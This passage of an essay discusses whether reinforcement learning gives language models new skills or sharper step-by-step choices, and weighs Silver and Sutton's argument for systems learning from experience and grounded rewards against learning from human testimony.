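The distinction between new and old abilities is also less clear than it seems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can make a model better at single steps and so able to complete long solutions. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it completes all ten about 35 per cent of the time. The model hasn't learned a new kind of step, but it can now solve problems it almost never solved before.

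The most detailed evidence comes from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's success on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4 per cent of tokens and raised success to 18.4 per cent. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised success to 13.2 per cent. A method that made the base model favour its own most probable solutions brought no consistent gain on these problems. The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution, but the trained model made better choices at a few important points.

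These experiments used fairly small models, so their results may not hold for large models trained for much longer. Even if training only improves selection, that matters for the argument about testimony. Before training, the model in the table solved 69 per cent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts but only 10 per cent on a single attempt, so someone who asked it a question once would usually have received a wrong answer. Louis's comparison of early and late bleeding similarly gave doctors a reason to doubt a treatment they already had, though it didn't give them a new one.

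### The case for learning mainly from experience

Silver and Sutton want AI systems to do much more of this testing themselves. They argue that developers are running out of good human data, and that such data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. Human judgement also limits a system, because a rater may reject a good idea whose value she doesn't recognise. They prefer "grounded rewards", which come from the consequences of an action. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but it would be better to bake the cake and ask people how it tastes.

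The people who eat the cake still give testimony, but it is more useful because they report a result instead of predicting one. Silver and Sutton accept this kind of human feedback. They also say that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns from experience that includes people.

They also warn that a system without such contact will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. They say that a system trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might reason about a physical problem as Newton did, and that people got past such ideas only by running experiments. This is a good argument that somebody must run experiments, but not that every learner must, since most physicists who accept quantum mechanics learned it from lectures and books. But a system meant to discover something new can't rely on others having already tested what it finds.

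Sutton presented the case again in a talk that the Alberta research institute Amii published in July 2025. In his conversation with Patel that September, he went further and called language models the wrong place to start. That claim is hard to reconcile with the essay's praise of AlphaProof, which started from human proofs. Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, and reportedly raised about a billion dollars, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). Like Sutton, he has money at stake in the argument.

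The best results so far come from mathematics and software, where a computer can test millions of attempts quickly and cheaply. When Patel cited the Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is different because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. A proof checker can't establish that a cassava root contains cyanide, because that requires testing the root.

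Most empirical claims are slower or harder to check. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug trial takes time even if a very capable system designs the drug. Nobody can rerun the fall of the Roman Empire, and doctors can't ethically feed moray eel to pregnant women to test its effects. Developers may then reward a system for something they can measure soon, such as the resting heart rate or hours of sleep that Silver and Sutton suggest for a health assistant. But a system can learn the wrong lesson even from a real outcome. In Louis's hospital, a system rewarded for how patients felt the next day would have received some evidence in favor of bleeding, because the young man with pneumonia felt much better before his illness got worse.

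### Whether a check needs a body

Where someone has stated the rules exactly, a learner can check its choices by calculation, without physical experience. AlphaGo Zero never handled a Go stone. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) reports that working through possible continuations before each move raised its rating from 3,055 to 5,185, compared with about 3,600 to 3,800 for top professionals.

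Checking a claim about the physical world requires an observation, but the learner doesn't have to make it in person. Astronomers learn about distant stars from instruments, often without going near the telescope. Silver and Sutton imagine systems that read environmental sensors, operate telescopes and direct robotic arms in laboratories. The results may reach the system as text, just as a report does, but a working thermometer's reading changes with the temperature, regardless of what people have written about the weather.

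A body doesn't guarantee good checks either. Galen dissected animals with his own hands and was still wrong about the human jaw.

A body does make many small checks easy, including unplanned ones. Sutton told Patel that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, because each person meets people and places that no training data could have covered. The shepherd may depend on books for the depth of the Pacific, but she can't look up whether the ice on her pond will hold this morning. She can step on the edge and listen for a crack. A sensor could also measure the ice, but only if someone had thought to put one there.
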